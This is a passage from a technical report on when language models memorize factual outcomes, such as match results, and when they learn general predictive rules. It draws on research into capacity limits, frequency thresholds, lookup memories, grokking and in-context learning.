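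Large language models are far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could hold 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text is about 7 terabytes. A typical passage that appears only once can leave little trace. A famous result is different because thousands of passages share it. Limited capacity therefore makes a model less likely to memorize any one report of the 2022 final without making it less likely to store the winner.

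### Different wordings of the same fact

In most of their experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li reworded each person's biography at every exposure, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. When they instead repeated one fixed biography per person 1,000 times, models stored almost as many bits. But in earlier work, they found that models trained on fixed biographies could use almost none of the information in them to answer questions.

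A likely explanation is that a model can predict a fixed paragraph by linking each phrase to the one before it. If the employer always follows the same sentence about a university, the model doesn't need to connect the employer to the person's name. When the wording and order change, the name is the most dependable clue, and a question will also contain it. In the earlier experiments, five rewordings were enough to make a fact usable.

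Varied wording also slowed forgetting in most of the tests on OLMo. Exact repetition raised the probability of the correct ending more at each exposure than paraphrasing did, even in paraphrased test sentences, but the model then forgot faster. By step 2,000 of Chang and colleagues' experiment, the two methods had produced a similar overall gain.

The number of copies of a match report is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will remember the result. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, the model gets at most fifty exposures to one wording, and developers usually remove many of these copies before training. A biography of the captain and a quiz question about the final add only two exposures, but they probably help the model more with a new question about the result.

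### Counting reports in real training text

Researchers don't control how often a fact appears in ordinary training text, so they have to count afterwards. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues related models' accuracy on factual questions to the number of relevant documents in their training text. Models appeared to learn much more slowly than in later experiments with invented facts. Gaber and colleagues suggest this may be because some documents mention the subject of a question without stating the answer, so the document count overstates how often the fact appeared.

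Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone. They counted more carefully by labeling the people, places and other things mentioned in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. For each question, they counted the chunks of text that mentioned both the subject and the answer. This count predicted accuracy better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. One of the models answered 66 percent of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 percent overall. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

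Frequency explained only part of what the model learned. Between checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in that interval, and forgot others that had appeared more than 1,000 times. It may have inferred some of the rare facts rather than recalled them, since a person's name can suggest a country or a religion. Among frequent facts, the model did better when the text named both the subject and the answer. A model may therefore learn less from a match report that calls the teams "the hosts" and "the visitors" than from a plain list of results.

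*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger body of text, the OLMo training data. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, it counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. Late in training, the proportion of facts that the 7-billion-parameter model recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents (correlation 0.93). The model learned common facts early. It answered about 80 percent of the English questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and improved very little over the next 1.5 trillion.

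Liu and colleagues also looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. For English, this threshold was 108 documents, which classified 82 percent of the facts correctly. That is only slightly better than assuming the model recalled every fact, which would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Only seven of the facts it recalled appeared in fewer than 108 documents, but about 200 of the facts it failed to recall appeared in 108 or more. So a hundred documents seem to be close to the minimum for recalling these facts, but they don't guarantee recall.

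The minimum number of repetitions probably falls as models grow. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on facts of varying obscurity, chosen to be hard to work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, so developers don't seem to have found a way to store more facts in the same number of parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one of that person's papers, systems, co-authors or affiliations.

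### A World Cup final, a league match and a local election

Documents that report a match result are harder to count than documents that give a country's capital. A page that mentions both France and Paris may well support the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital. But a page about the 2022 final that mentions both France and Argentina could be a preview, which doesn't say who won. A useful count would include only documents that state the result.

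As a rough guide, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, a million times. The result of a World Cup final presumably appears less often. The numbers of reports in the table are assumptions, and the gaps are averages for a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

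| Event | Assumed number of reports | Average gap between reports |
|---|---|---|
| World Cup final | 100,000 | 150 million tokens |
| Routine league match | 100 | 150 billion tokens |
| Local council election | 5 | 3 trillion tokens |

Estimates of how long OLMo keeps a memory without a repetition range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. The final comes up often enough for a model to store its result on any of these estimates. The gap between reports of the league match falls within the range, so a model might or might not store its result. The council election comes up too rarely for memories of it to build up, although a model may still partly remember a report it reads shortly before training ends. Developers can also change how often a model sees a report by training on some sources, such as Wikipedia, several times.

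When storage is this slow, a process model becomes worth having at far fewer matches than in the football example. The break-even point there was about 7,100 matches, assuming memory didn't help with the first five reports of each. It falls to about 700 if memory doesn't help with the first 50 reports, and to about 120 if it doesn't help with the first 300. The last figure is probably too low, because memory starts to help well before recall is reliable. But for league matches with around a hundred reports each, some ability to model football would improve a language model's predictions for most of its training, even if it could recall many of the results by the end.

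## How limited capacity decides which outcomes are stored

The 1.2 million match results in Shelopugin and Sirotkin's dataset would fit easily into a 7-billion-parameter model, but the bits used to store them could instead hold grammar, spelling or more common facts. A result is worth storing only if it lowers the loss more than anything else those bits could hold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) worked out what this implies for rare facts and tested it on language models. They found that a model can be trained on a fact thousands of times without learning it, even when the model has ample capacity.

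### What a bit of capacity is worth

Gu and colleagues compare training to a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods. If the goods are divisible, the best method is to start with whatever has the highest value for the space it takes. For a language model, the space is its capacity, M bits, and the value is the reduction in average loss per token. The theory describes an ideal learner, which reaches the lowest loss possible for any learner that retains at most M bits about the world behind its text. It doesn't describe how training reaches that loss.

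Suppose first that the text consists only of random facts, such as people's birth years, and that each fact comes up with the same frequency p. Theorem 4.2 gives the ideal learner's loss:

F(M) = C + p × max(H_tot − M, 0)

H_tot is the total number of bits in all the facts, and C is the loss that remains once the model has stored them all. A model that stores M bits is missing the other H_tot − M, and each missing bit adds one bit of loss whenever its fact comes up. If a fact comes up once in a million tokens, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit per token. Storing the next bit lowers it by the same amount, so the loss falls linearly with M and there is no threshold.

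A threshold appears when the facts make up only a share r of the text and the rest is web pages. Web text offers diminishing returns, because the first bits of capacity capture patterns in almost every sentence and later bits capture rarer ones. Let s(M) be the amount by which one more bit lowers the loss on web text for a model that already uses M bits on it. An extra bit lowers the overall loss by r × p if it holds part of a fact, and by (1 − r) × s(M) if it improves the predictions of web text. According to Theorem 4.3, the ideal learner then behaves as follows:

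- It stores none of the facts if r × p is less than (1 − r) × s(M). Even the last bit of its capacity does more good on web text.
- It stores all of them if r × p is more than (1 − r) × s(M − H_tot). Taking bits away from web text lowers the overall loss until every fact fits.

The facts are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at nearly the same model size. A model just below that size may store none of them, even if they would take up only a small part of its capacity.

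### How the threshold falls as models grow

The loss on web text usually falls as a power of model size:

F_web(M) = C + A × M^(−α)

The value of one more bit is the slope of this curve, s(M) = αA × M^(−(α+1)). A single fact has an overall frequency of f = r × p, and when r is small, 1 − r is close to 1. Setting the value of a bit of the fact equal to the value of a bit of web text gives the threshold frequency:

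f_thres ≈ αA × M^(−(α+1))

Experiments can use the number of parameters as a proxy for M. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters even when the training sequences have no pattern.

Gu and colleagues measured the threshold directly. They divided 10,000 invented biographies into 100 groups, some far more frequent than others, and made the biographies 1 percent of the training text. Going from the most frequent group to the least, they set each model's threshold at the frequency of the first group on which its accuracy fell below 80 percent. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. They then estimated α at about 0.283 from the loss of models of different sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. This predicts an exponent of 1.283, reasonably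 close to the measured one. A model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare at the measured exponent, or 19 times as rare at the predicted one.

### Thousands of exposures without learning

In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available research models, and biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. The wording and sentence order of each biography changed at every exposure. A model had to give each attribute, such as the person's employer, word for word, and random guessing would succeed about 0.4 percent of the time. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, mixing biographies of 320,000 people with FineWeb-Edu in different proportions.

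| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy of the 70-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The rise was more gradual than it would be for an ideal learner, but the models learned almost nothing below a share of about 0.3. The change was sharper for models with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. Their accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 0.3 and reached about 80 percent at 0.4. Accuracy jumped similarly when Gu and colleagues held the share fixed and increased the number of parameters.

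Longer training did not help a model with few biographies in its text. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long on text that was 20% biographies, until it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model to about 2 bits per parameter, because the biographies had no other text to compete with. Lack of room can't explain the difference, since the attributes of 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits and Gu and colleagues' model could hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

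If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the biographies' share would double the training needed to reach a given accuracy. This roughly held at shares above 0.4. Below that, the training needed grew much faster, and at 0.25 it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

Gu and colleagues found that a model can learn more from fewer biographies. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies that made up 20 percent of the training text. When the researchers kept only 720,000 and repeated them more often to fill the same share, accuracy rose to 39.8 percent. With 800,000, it was only 1.2 percent. The model with 720,000 biographies was trained on each one about 90 times, while another model was trained on each of the 1.28 million about 200 times and learned nothing. How often a fact appears relative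 to other text can therefore matter more than the total number of times the model is trained on it.

The capacity limit may take effect through forgetting. Chang and colleagues found that a model's memory of a fact fades as it trains on other text, and a model with little spare capacity would presumably overwrite that memory sooner. The ideal-learner theory doesn't address forgetting, so it can't replace the estimates of how long a memory lasts.

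The amount of text a fact takes up also affects whether a model stores it. Gu and colleagues continued training a Pythia model on real Wikipedia biographies and added compact entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the biographies' total share of the training data at 0.1. When the added entries amounted to 30 percent of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many birth dates. League tables and lists of scores may likewise help a model store results, because they fit many more outcomes on a page than match reports do.

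### The threshold in larger models

Researchers cannot control how often a fact appears in the training text of an existing commercial model, so Gu and colleagues used the popularity of the fact's subject as a substitute. They tested models on PopQA, which contains 14,000 questions about facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and measures each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

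Page views are a rough measure of frequency, and Gottesman and colleagues found that they predict accuracy less well than counts of the relevant text do. The relationship is also too loose for precise estimates about a single model. Gu and colleagues fitted one line to 30 models and estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

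In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar account by treating a language model as the first message of a two-part code. In their theory, a model of limited size learns syntax first and then facts in order of frequency. When they trained models on biographies whose frequencies followed a power law, the smallest learned only the most frequent biographies, and larger models also learned rarer ones.

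Across a mixture of real facts, recall improves gradually. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026, *Predictable Confabulations*) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The quality of the references rose along a smooth S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of the number of scholarly works on the topic. Across the 16 models with known sizes, these two quantities explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. Each fact could still have its own threshold, because every topic includes both famous and obscure papers, and the curve combines them. League matches would probably show the same gradual pattern, with a derby crossing its threshold long before a mid-table draw.

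### Adding a process model

A process model also takes up capacity, and general procedures have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues mixed examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers into web text. As with biographies, accuracy stayed low until the share of examples or the size of the model passed a critical point. A 70-million-parameter model then answered 60 percent of new questions correctly after reading fewer than 3,500 of about 10^60 possible lists. It must have learned a procedure, because memorizing so few lists could not have helped with new ones.

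Bits that store a procedure lower the loss on every example that uses it, whereas bits that store a birth date help only with that date. Gu and colleagues treat facts as independent, so their theorems don't cover a process model that helps predict many outcomes. The extension below is this report's own derivation.

Let fᵢ be the frequency of outcome i, meaning the fraction of training tokens at which a model has to predict it. Let λ be the amount by which the last bit of capacity used elsewhere reduces average loss per token. As before, H is the uncertainty of an outcome in bits, I is the part of that uncertainty that a process model removes, and K is the size of the process model. We ignore the capacity needed to link a stored outcome to its event, and assume that the outcomes and the process model take up too little capacity to change λ.

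Storing outcome i takes H bits and lowers the loss by fᵢ × H, while using those bits elsewhere would lower it by λ × H. The outcome is therefore worth storing if fᵢ exceeds λ, whatever the value of H. Without a process model, each outcome adds H × min(fᵢ, λ) to the loss, on the outcome itself if it isn't stored or elsewhere if it is.

What a process model adds depends on what the entries can hold. Suppose that a stored entry can reuse the process model and hold only the residual. Each outcome then costs (H − I) × min(fᵢ, λ), and the process model itself costs λ × K. Dividing by λ shows that the process model pays when

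I × Σ min(fᵢ/λ, 1) > K

A stored outcome counts as one full event in this sum, and an unstored one counts as the fraction fᵢ/λ. When λ is close to zero, every outcome counts fully and the condition becomes I × N > K, the same as for a table with unlimited room.

In Li's example, someone who knows roughly when organizations are founded can narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities. That leaves a residual of about 9 bits to store, instead of the 32 bits of an arbitrary computer integer.

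Now suppose that entries can't reuse the process model, so that each must hold the whole outcome. The process model then does nothing for stored outcomes, and it pays when

I × Σ fᵢ/λ > K, with the sum taken over unstored outcomes only

This second condition slightly understates the value of a process model. A good forecast makes an outcome less worth storing, so the threshold rises from λ to λ × H/(H − I), and some outcomes no longer need to be stored. For football, where I is 0.14 bits and H is 1.54 bits, the threshold rises by 10 percent. For US state elections, where H is 1 bit and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts removed about 0.82 bits, it rises more than fivefold.

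Larger models have a lower λ, because they have already used their capacity for everything more valuable. If entries hold only residuals, a lower λ can only make a process model more useful, since each term in the sum either grows or stays at 1. If entries hold whole outcomes, each unstored outcome has more weight in a larger model, but more outcomes are frequent enough to store and so drop out of the sum. For a fixed set of events, a large enough model would store every outcome, so its process model would save nothing.

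### A famous, a routine and an obscure match

Suppose a text covers 100 famous finals with 100,000 reports each, 50,000 routine league matches with 100 reports each, and 500,000 obscure lower-division matches with five reports each. λ sets the number of reports an outcome needs to be worth storing at 1,000 in a small model, 50 in a medium model and two in a large model. At the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, the large model would have about 220 times the capacity of the small one.

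The table gives the weight of one match of each kind and the number of bits of capacity a process model would be worth at I = 0.14.

| What an entry holds | Match | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the residual | Famous | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the residual | Routine | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the residual | Obscure | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only the residual | Process model's worth | 1,060 bits | 14,000 bits | 77,000 bits |
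| The whole outcome | Famous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole outcome | Routine | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole outcome | Obscure | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The whole outcome | Process model's worth | 1,050 bits | 7,000 bits | 0 bits |

In the small model, a process model isn't worth the 5,000 bits it takes up, whether entries hold residuals or whole outcomes. In the medium model, it is worth the space in both cases. In the large model, its benefit far outweighs the space it takes up if entries hold residuals, but it has no benefit if they hold whole outcomes. The 100 famous matches are too few to affect any of these totals much.

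Restoring the overhead of 5 bits per entry would raise the thresholds. A football result would have to come up about four times as often to be worth storing, because the overhead is much larger than the 1.54 bits of the outcome. Even the large model would then not store the results of the obscure matches.

The zero in the last column also leaves out the first report of each match, which even the largest model has to predict without a stored result. If such predictions make up a fraction g of the training tokens, they add I × g/λ to the left side of both conditions, and this term grows as λ falls. In the large model, the first reports of the 550,100 matches add about 38,500 bits, which easily justifies the process model even if every entry holds a whole outcome. Forecasting is therefore always of some use when a model trains on a steady supply of new events. It can stop being useful when a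 model trains repeatedly on the same events. Whether it does depends on whether networks really store residuals, which experiments would need to test.

The closest published result supports the idea that rules and facts share a limited capacity, but it covers a different kind of rule. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the information a model retains into rules, facts that can't be derived from the rules, and a record of which examples the model happened to read. They prove that at a fixed capacity, the more bits a model uses for rules, the fewer it has left for separating true facts from false ones.

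Xu and colleagues trained small models on invented relations in which two basic facts imply a third. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of facts the same. With more rules, the models accepted more false versions of the basic facts when the confidence threshold was low enough to accept every true one. Larger models had less trouble. These rules don't make the basic facts any shorter to store, so learning them only uses up capacity. A model of football would also use capacity, but it could recover some by shortening the entries for individual results.

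### Models with a separate lookup memory

In an ordinary language model, facts and process models share the same parameters and the same computation. Some newer designs add a separate memory where storing more takes little extra computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram, built by DeepSeek. A hash function turns the last two or three tokens into addresses in a large table, and the model reads the entries at those addresses. A gate then reduces their influence if they don't fit the context. A bigger table needs no more computation per token, because the model reads the same number of entries each time.

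Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They kept the total number of parameters fixed and varied the split of inactive parameters between the experts and Engram's table. The loss was lowest when the table held about 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters, and it rose when the share was larger or smaller. When the table was too large, the model had too little capacity left for computation.

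They then compared models trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same computation per token. The first Engram model had as many parameters as the baseline, with 5.7 billion of them in its table. The second kept the same experts but had 18.5 billion parameters in its table. In the results table below, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Test | Baseline, 26.7 billion parameters | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
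|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

In models of equal size, the lookup memory improved reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the memory doing some of the work that the model's early layers would otherwise do. An ordinary model needs about six layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person, and a lookup table can supply much of that representation at once. The fifth layer of the Engram model, which has the lookup memory, most resembled the twelfth layer of the baseline.

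The model nevertheless depended on the table for facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81 and 93 percent. Some of the fall may be due to the sudden change, since the model had never trained without the table.

In the terms of the derivation, a table of this kind makes outcomes easier to store without taking computation away from anything else. The reasoning scores suggest that lookup requiring little computation need not weaken general abilities, but none of these tests measured forecasting. Engram's addresses also cover at most three tokens. That is enough for a person's name, but identifying the event in a match report usually takes two teams and a date, so the rest of the network still has to link the event to its result.

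Other models also use similar memories. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among those that use hashed tables with gates. These tables don't always help. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models called Logos and Praxis, says that training almost closed the gates on their Engram-style tables. The early layers of Logos already combined neighboring tokens, and the noisy lookups did more harm than good. Removing the tables barely hurt performance, so the developers released both models without them.

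An external database more directly changes what a model is trained to memorize. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) train a model to look up some facts in a database, and they exclude the retrieved values from the training loss. Predicting those values correctly doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't encourage the model to memorize them. If the database held match results, training wouldn't encourage the model to forecast them either.

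## When training produces a rule and when it produces a table

Experiments on small networks give more direct evidence of what a network will learn than description lengths do. The researchers generate the data themselves, so they know both the rule behind it and how large a table would have to be to replace that rule.

### Modular arithmetic and grokking

In modular arithmetic, counting returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. If the modulus p is prime, every division by a nonzero number has exactly one answer, so there are p × (p − 1) possible questions, or 12,656 for p = 113. A researcher can train a network on half of them and test it on the rest. A network that has learned to divide gets both halves right, while one that has stored a table of the training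 answers does no better than chance on the test half.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on problems of this kind. The networks soon answered nearly all the training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions. Much later in training, their test accuracy rose steeply. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking". The networks first memorized a table and later learned a rule, although the training data never changed.

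Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attributed the delay to a difference in efficiency between two circuits, parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation. A memorizing circuit forms quickly, while a generalizing circuit forms slowly but is more efficient because it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, gradually shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit.

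Each additional training example makes the memorizing circuit less efficient, because it must store one more answer, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some number of examples, called the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a dataset below this size, and they observed this.

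The break-even point in the football example follows the same logic, because a table grows with the number of distinct events and a process model doesn't. The circuit account compares solutions by the size of their parameters instead of by bits. It explains which solution a network ends up with after long training, but it explains less about how large a network must be to memorize first.

### Timing memorization and generalization

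In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how fast each kind of learning happens. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division questions for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs for each combination. They defined generalization time as the number of epochs, or passes through the training questions, before a model answered 99 percent of the test questions correctly.

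To time memorization, the researchers generated as many random inputs with random labels as there were training questions, and counted the epochs until the model got 99 percent of those labels right. They couldn't use the training questions themselves because a model that learns to divide also gets those answers right.

Song and Ye measured capacity with random labels, much as Morris and colleagues had with random strings, but got 0.785 bits per parameter instead of 3.6. Such figures therefore depend heavily on the design of the network and its training. For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 answers of about 6.85 bits each, or 43,000 bits. Storing them at 0.785 bits per parameter takes about 55,000 parameters.

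If capacity alone decided the matter, models above that size would memorize first and smaller ones would have to find the rule. Song and Ye found three regimes instead:

- The smallest models learned neither the table nor the rule in the time available.
- Somewhat larger models learned the rule without memorizing the training answers first, even when they had ample room for them.
- Models that were larger still memorized the answers first and generalized later.

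For p = 107, a model with about 137,000 parameters could hold 2.8 times as many bits as the training answers contain, yet it generalized with no delay in at least one of its ten runs. With 145,000 parameters, the model memorized first in all ten runs, though the shortest delay before test accuracy followed was one epoch.

Having room for a table is therefore not enough, because a model also needs time to fill it. Song and Ye found that memorization time depended almost entirely on f, the share of a model's capacity that the labels would take up:

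memorization time ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 × f) epochs

Labels that would fill a tenth of the model take about 37 epochs to memorize, and labels that would fill half of it take about 3,100. The same labels fill a smaller fraction of a larger model, so larger models memorize them much faster. Generalization also speeds up with size, but less steeply at first. Grokking should begin at about the size where memorization becomes faster than generalization. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. These predictions were also better than those based on capacity alone.

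Generalization may seem to come before memorization partly because of how the two were scored. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network, and test accuracy with it off. When they measured training accuracy without dropout, models reached 99 percent two to fourteen times sooner. Some models that seemed to generalize first may therefore have memorized the answers earlier than they appeared to.

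To predict what would happen for other primes, Song and Ye fitted one formula to each time, where P is the number of parameters:

generalization time = A × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.11)

memorization time = 2.9 × e^(15.5 × f)

The constants in the memorization formula differ from the earlier ones because this fit uses a narrower range of f. In a very large model f is close to zero, so memorization time levels off at about three epochs, while generalization time keeps falling. The formulas therefore predict that grokking occurs only within a range of model sizes, and that very large models would again generalize before they memorize.

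A larger prime means more training answers, which increases the time needed to memorize them but not the time needed to generalize. The band narrows as p grows and disappears at about 168 (95 percent interval 149 to 193), above which no model of any size should consistently memorize first. When Song and Ye tested larger primes, they still found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Models still learned at p = 199, where 157 of 190 runs generalized without delay and 30 memorized first.

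More distinct events should also favor a process model of football, because a table of results takes longer to memorize when it has more entries. But even with a process model, the language model would still have to memorize most of the information in each result, which it doesn't have to do once it has learned the rule for division.

### Short rules that are hard to learn

A rule that takes few bits to write down can still be hard for a network to find. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits describe any such rule completely. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to continue a row of 20 cells for eight steps under three rules.

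The models learned Rule 110 easily. They also learned Rule 90, in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, but took longer when they had more training examples. They rarely learned Rule 150, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbors.

The rules differ in how much it helps to know only some of the cells. Under Rule 110, knowing the most informative single cell reduces the uncertainty about the next value by 0.09 bits, and knowing the most informative pair reduces it by 0.75 bits. Under Rule 90, no single cell gives any information, but the most informative pair determines the next value. Rule 150 requires all three cells before there is any reduction in uncertainty. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it can start learning a rule more easily when knowing some of the cells already improves predictions.

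The researchers tested this explanation by training models on rows with more ones than zeros. Under Rule 90, this imbalance makes single cells informative. The models learned the rule faster, even though the test rows were as varied as before. Small random samples contain similar imbalances by chance, and larger samples even them out, which may be why more examples slowed learning.

In football, knowing only which team is at home improves a forecast slightly, and knowing which team has won more often improves it further. A language model can therefore start forecasting with very little knowledge of the game and refine its forecasts later, but it won't necessarily learn what causes the results.

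### Learning from a limited set of tasks

A model can memorize the circumstances behind outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. For example, it might store a rating for each club, which helps only with clubs in its training data. Learning to estimate a club's strength from results earlier in the passage also helps with clubs that weren't in that data.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple version of this choice. Each task has eight hidden weights. The transformer reads up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and an output, the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. It must predict each output from the examples before it. The numbers and the noise are new every time, so only the weights are worth memorizing.

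There are two ideal ways to make these predictions. One uses a list of all the training tasks and averages their weights, giving task i an influence proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly soon count for almost nothing. The other method, ridge regression, has no list and estimates the weights directly from the examples. The list gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while ridge regression is best for new tasks.

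When trained on few tasks, the transformer behaved as if it used the list. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, longer training made its predictions more like those from the list. Above that threshold, longer training made them more like those from ridge regression, even though the list would have given a lower training loss. With 32,768 tasks, the standard training run included about 3,900 sequences from each task, so too little repetition probably doesn't explain the change.

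A smaller transformer crossed over between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the larger transformer wider had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Limited capacity therefore seems to matter in small models, but it can't fully explain the change in the larger one.

### Weighing loss against complexity

The threshold could reflect a balance between how well each method fits the data and how complicated it is. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as the gradual updating of a belief about which method is better. Their formula gives η, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing:

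η = γ × n^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here n is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing method's average loss on training tasks minus the memorizing method's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing methods, estimated by compressing the code and data each requires. The memorizing method needs the whole list of tasks, so K_M grows with every task added. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models.

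The transformer's prediction is then a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on memorizing. If α were 0 and both β and γ were 1, the formula would make the same comparison as a two-part code. A positive α means that the effect of evidence from the data keeps growing as data is added, but by less each time.

Early in training, n is small and the complexity term dominates, so the model prefers the simpler, generalizing method. The complexity term stays the same as training continues, but the advantage of memorizing on the training tasks keeps adding up. Eventually it can outweigh the extra complexity, and a model that once generalized starts to rely on its list. Setting η to zero gives the step at which this happens:

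n* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The crossover takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows. With enough tasks, the two methods may make nearly identical predictions. ΔL then approaches zero, and the crossover may never happen. Wider networks memorize more because β falls with width, which reduces the penalty for complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on labeling items, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. The predicted weights correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with measurements of how closely the transformers matched each method. That is a very good fit for a formula with only three adjustable constants, but all three problems are simple enough for two methods to explain nearly everything the transformers do.

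The results conflict in one respect with those of Raventós and colleagues, who reported that, above the threshold, a transformer only moves closer to the generalizing method. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues studied a different problem, and a drift that slow would be easy to miss. If it also occurs in language models, a model that has learned to forecast well could still gradually shift to recalling results when it is trained repeatedly on the same matches.

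### Which method a network learns first

Complexity is one possible explanation for a threshold, but Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found a threshold that depended on learning speeds. Their one-layer transformer read 100 labeled items, then one of them again without its label. It could copy the label from earlier in the sequence or recall it from previous training. The labels were random, so only copying would work for new items.

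The network recalled the labels when the training data contained fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it contained more. The part of the network that memorized could have stored many more labels given enough time. The time needed to memorize grew as the number of items to the power of 0.7, but the time needed to learn copying didn't depend on that number. The network learned to copy only if it did so before recall had removed most of the loss.

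The theory also predicted that the threshold would rise in proportion to sequence length raised to the power of 1/0.7, or 1.43, because longer sequences make copying slower to learn. The measured exponent was 1.41. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters ended up either recalling or copying, and few did something in between.

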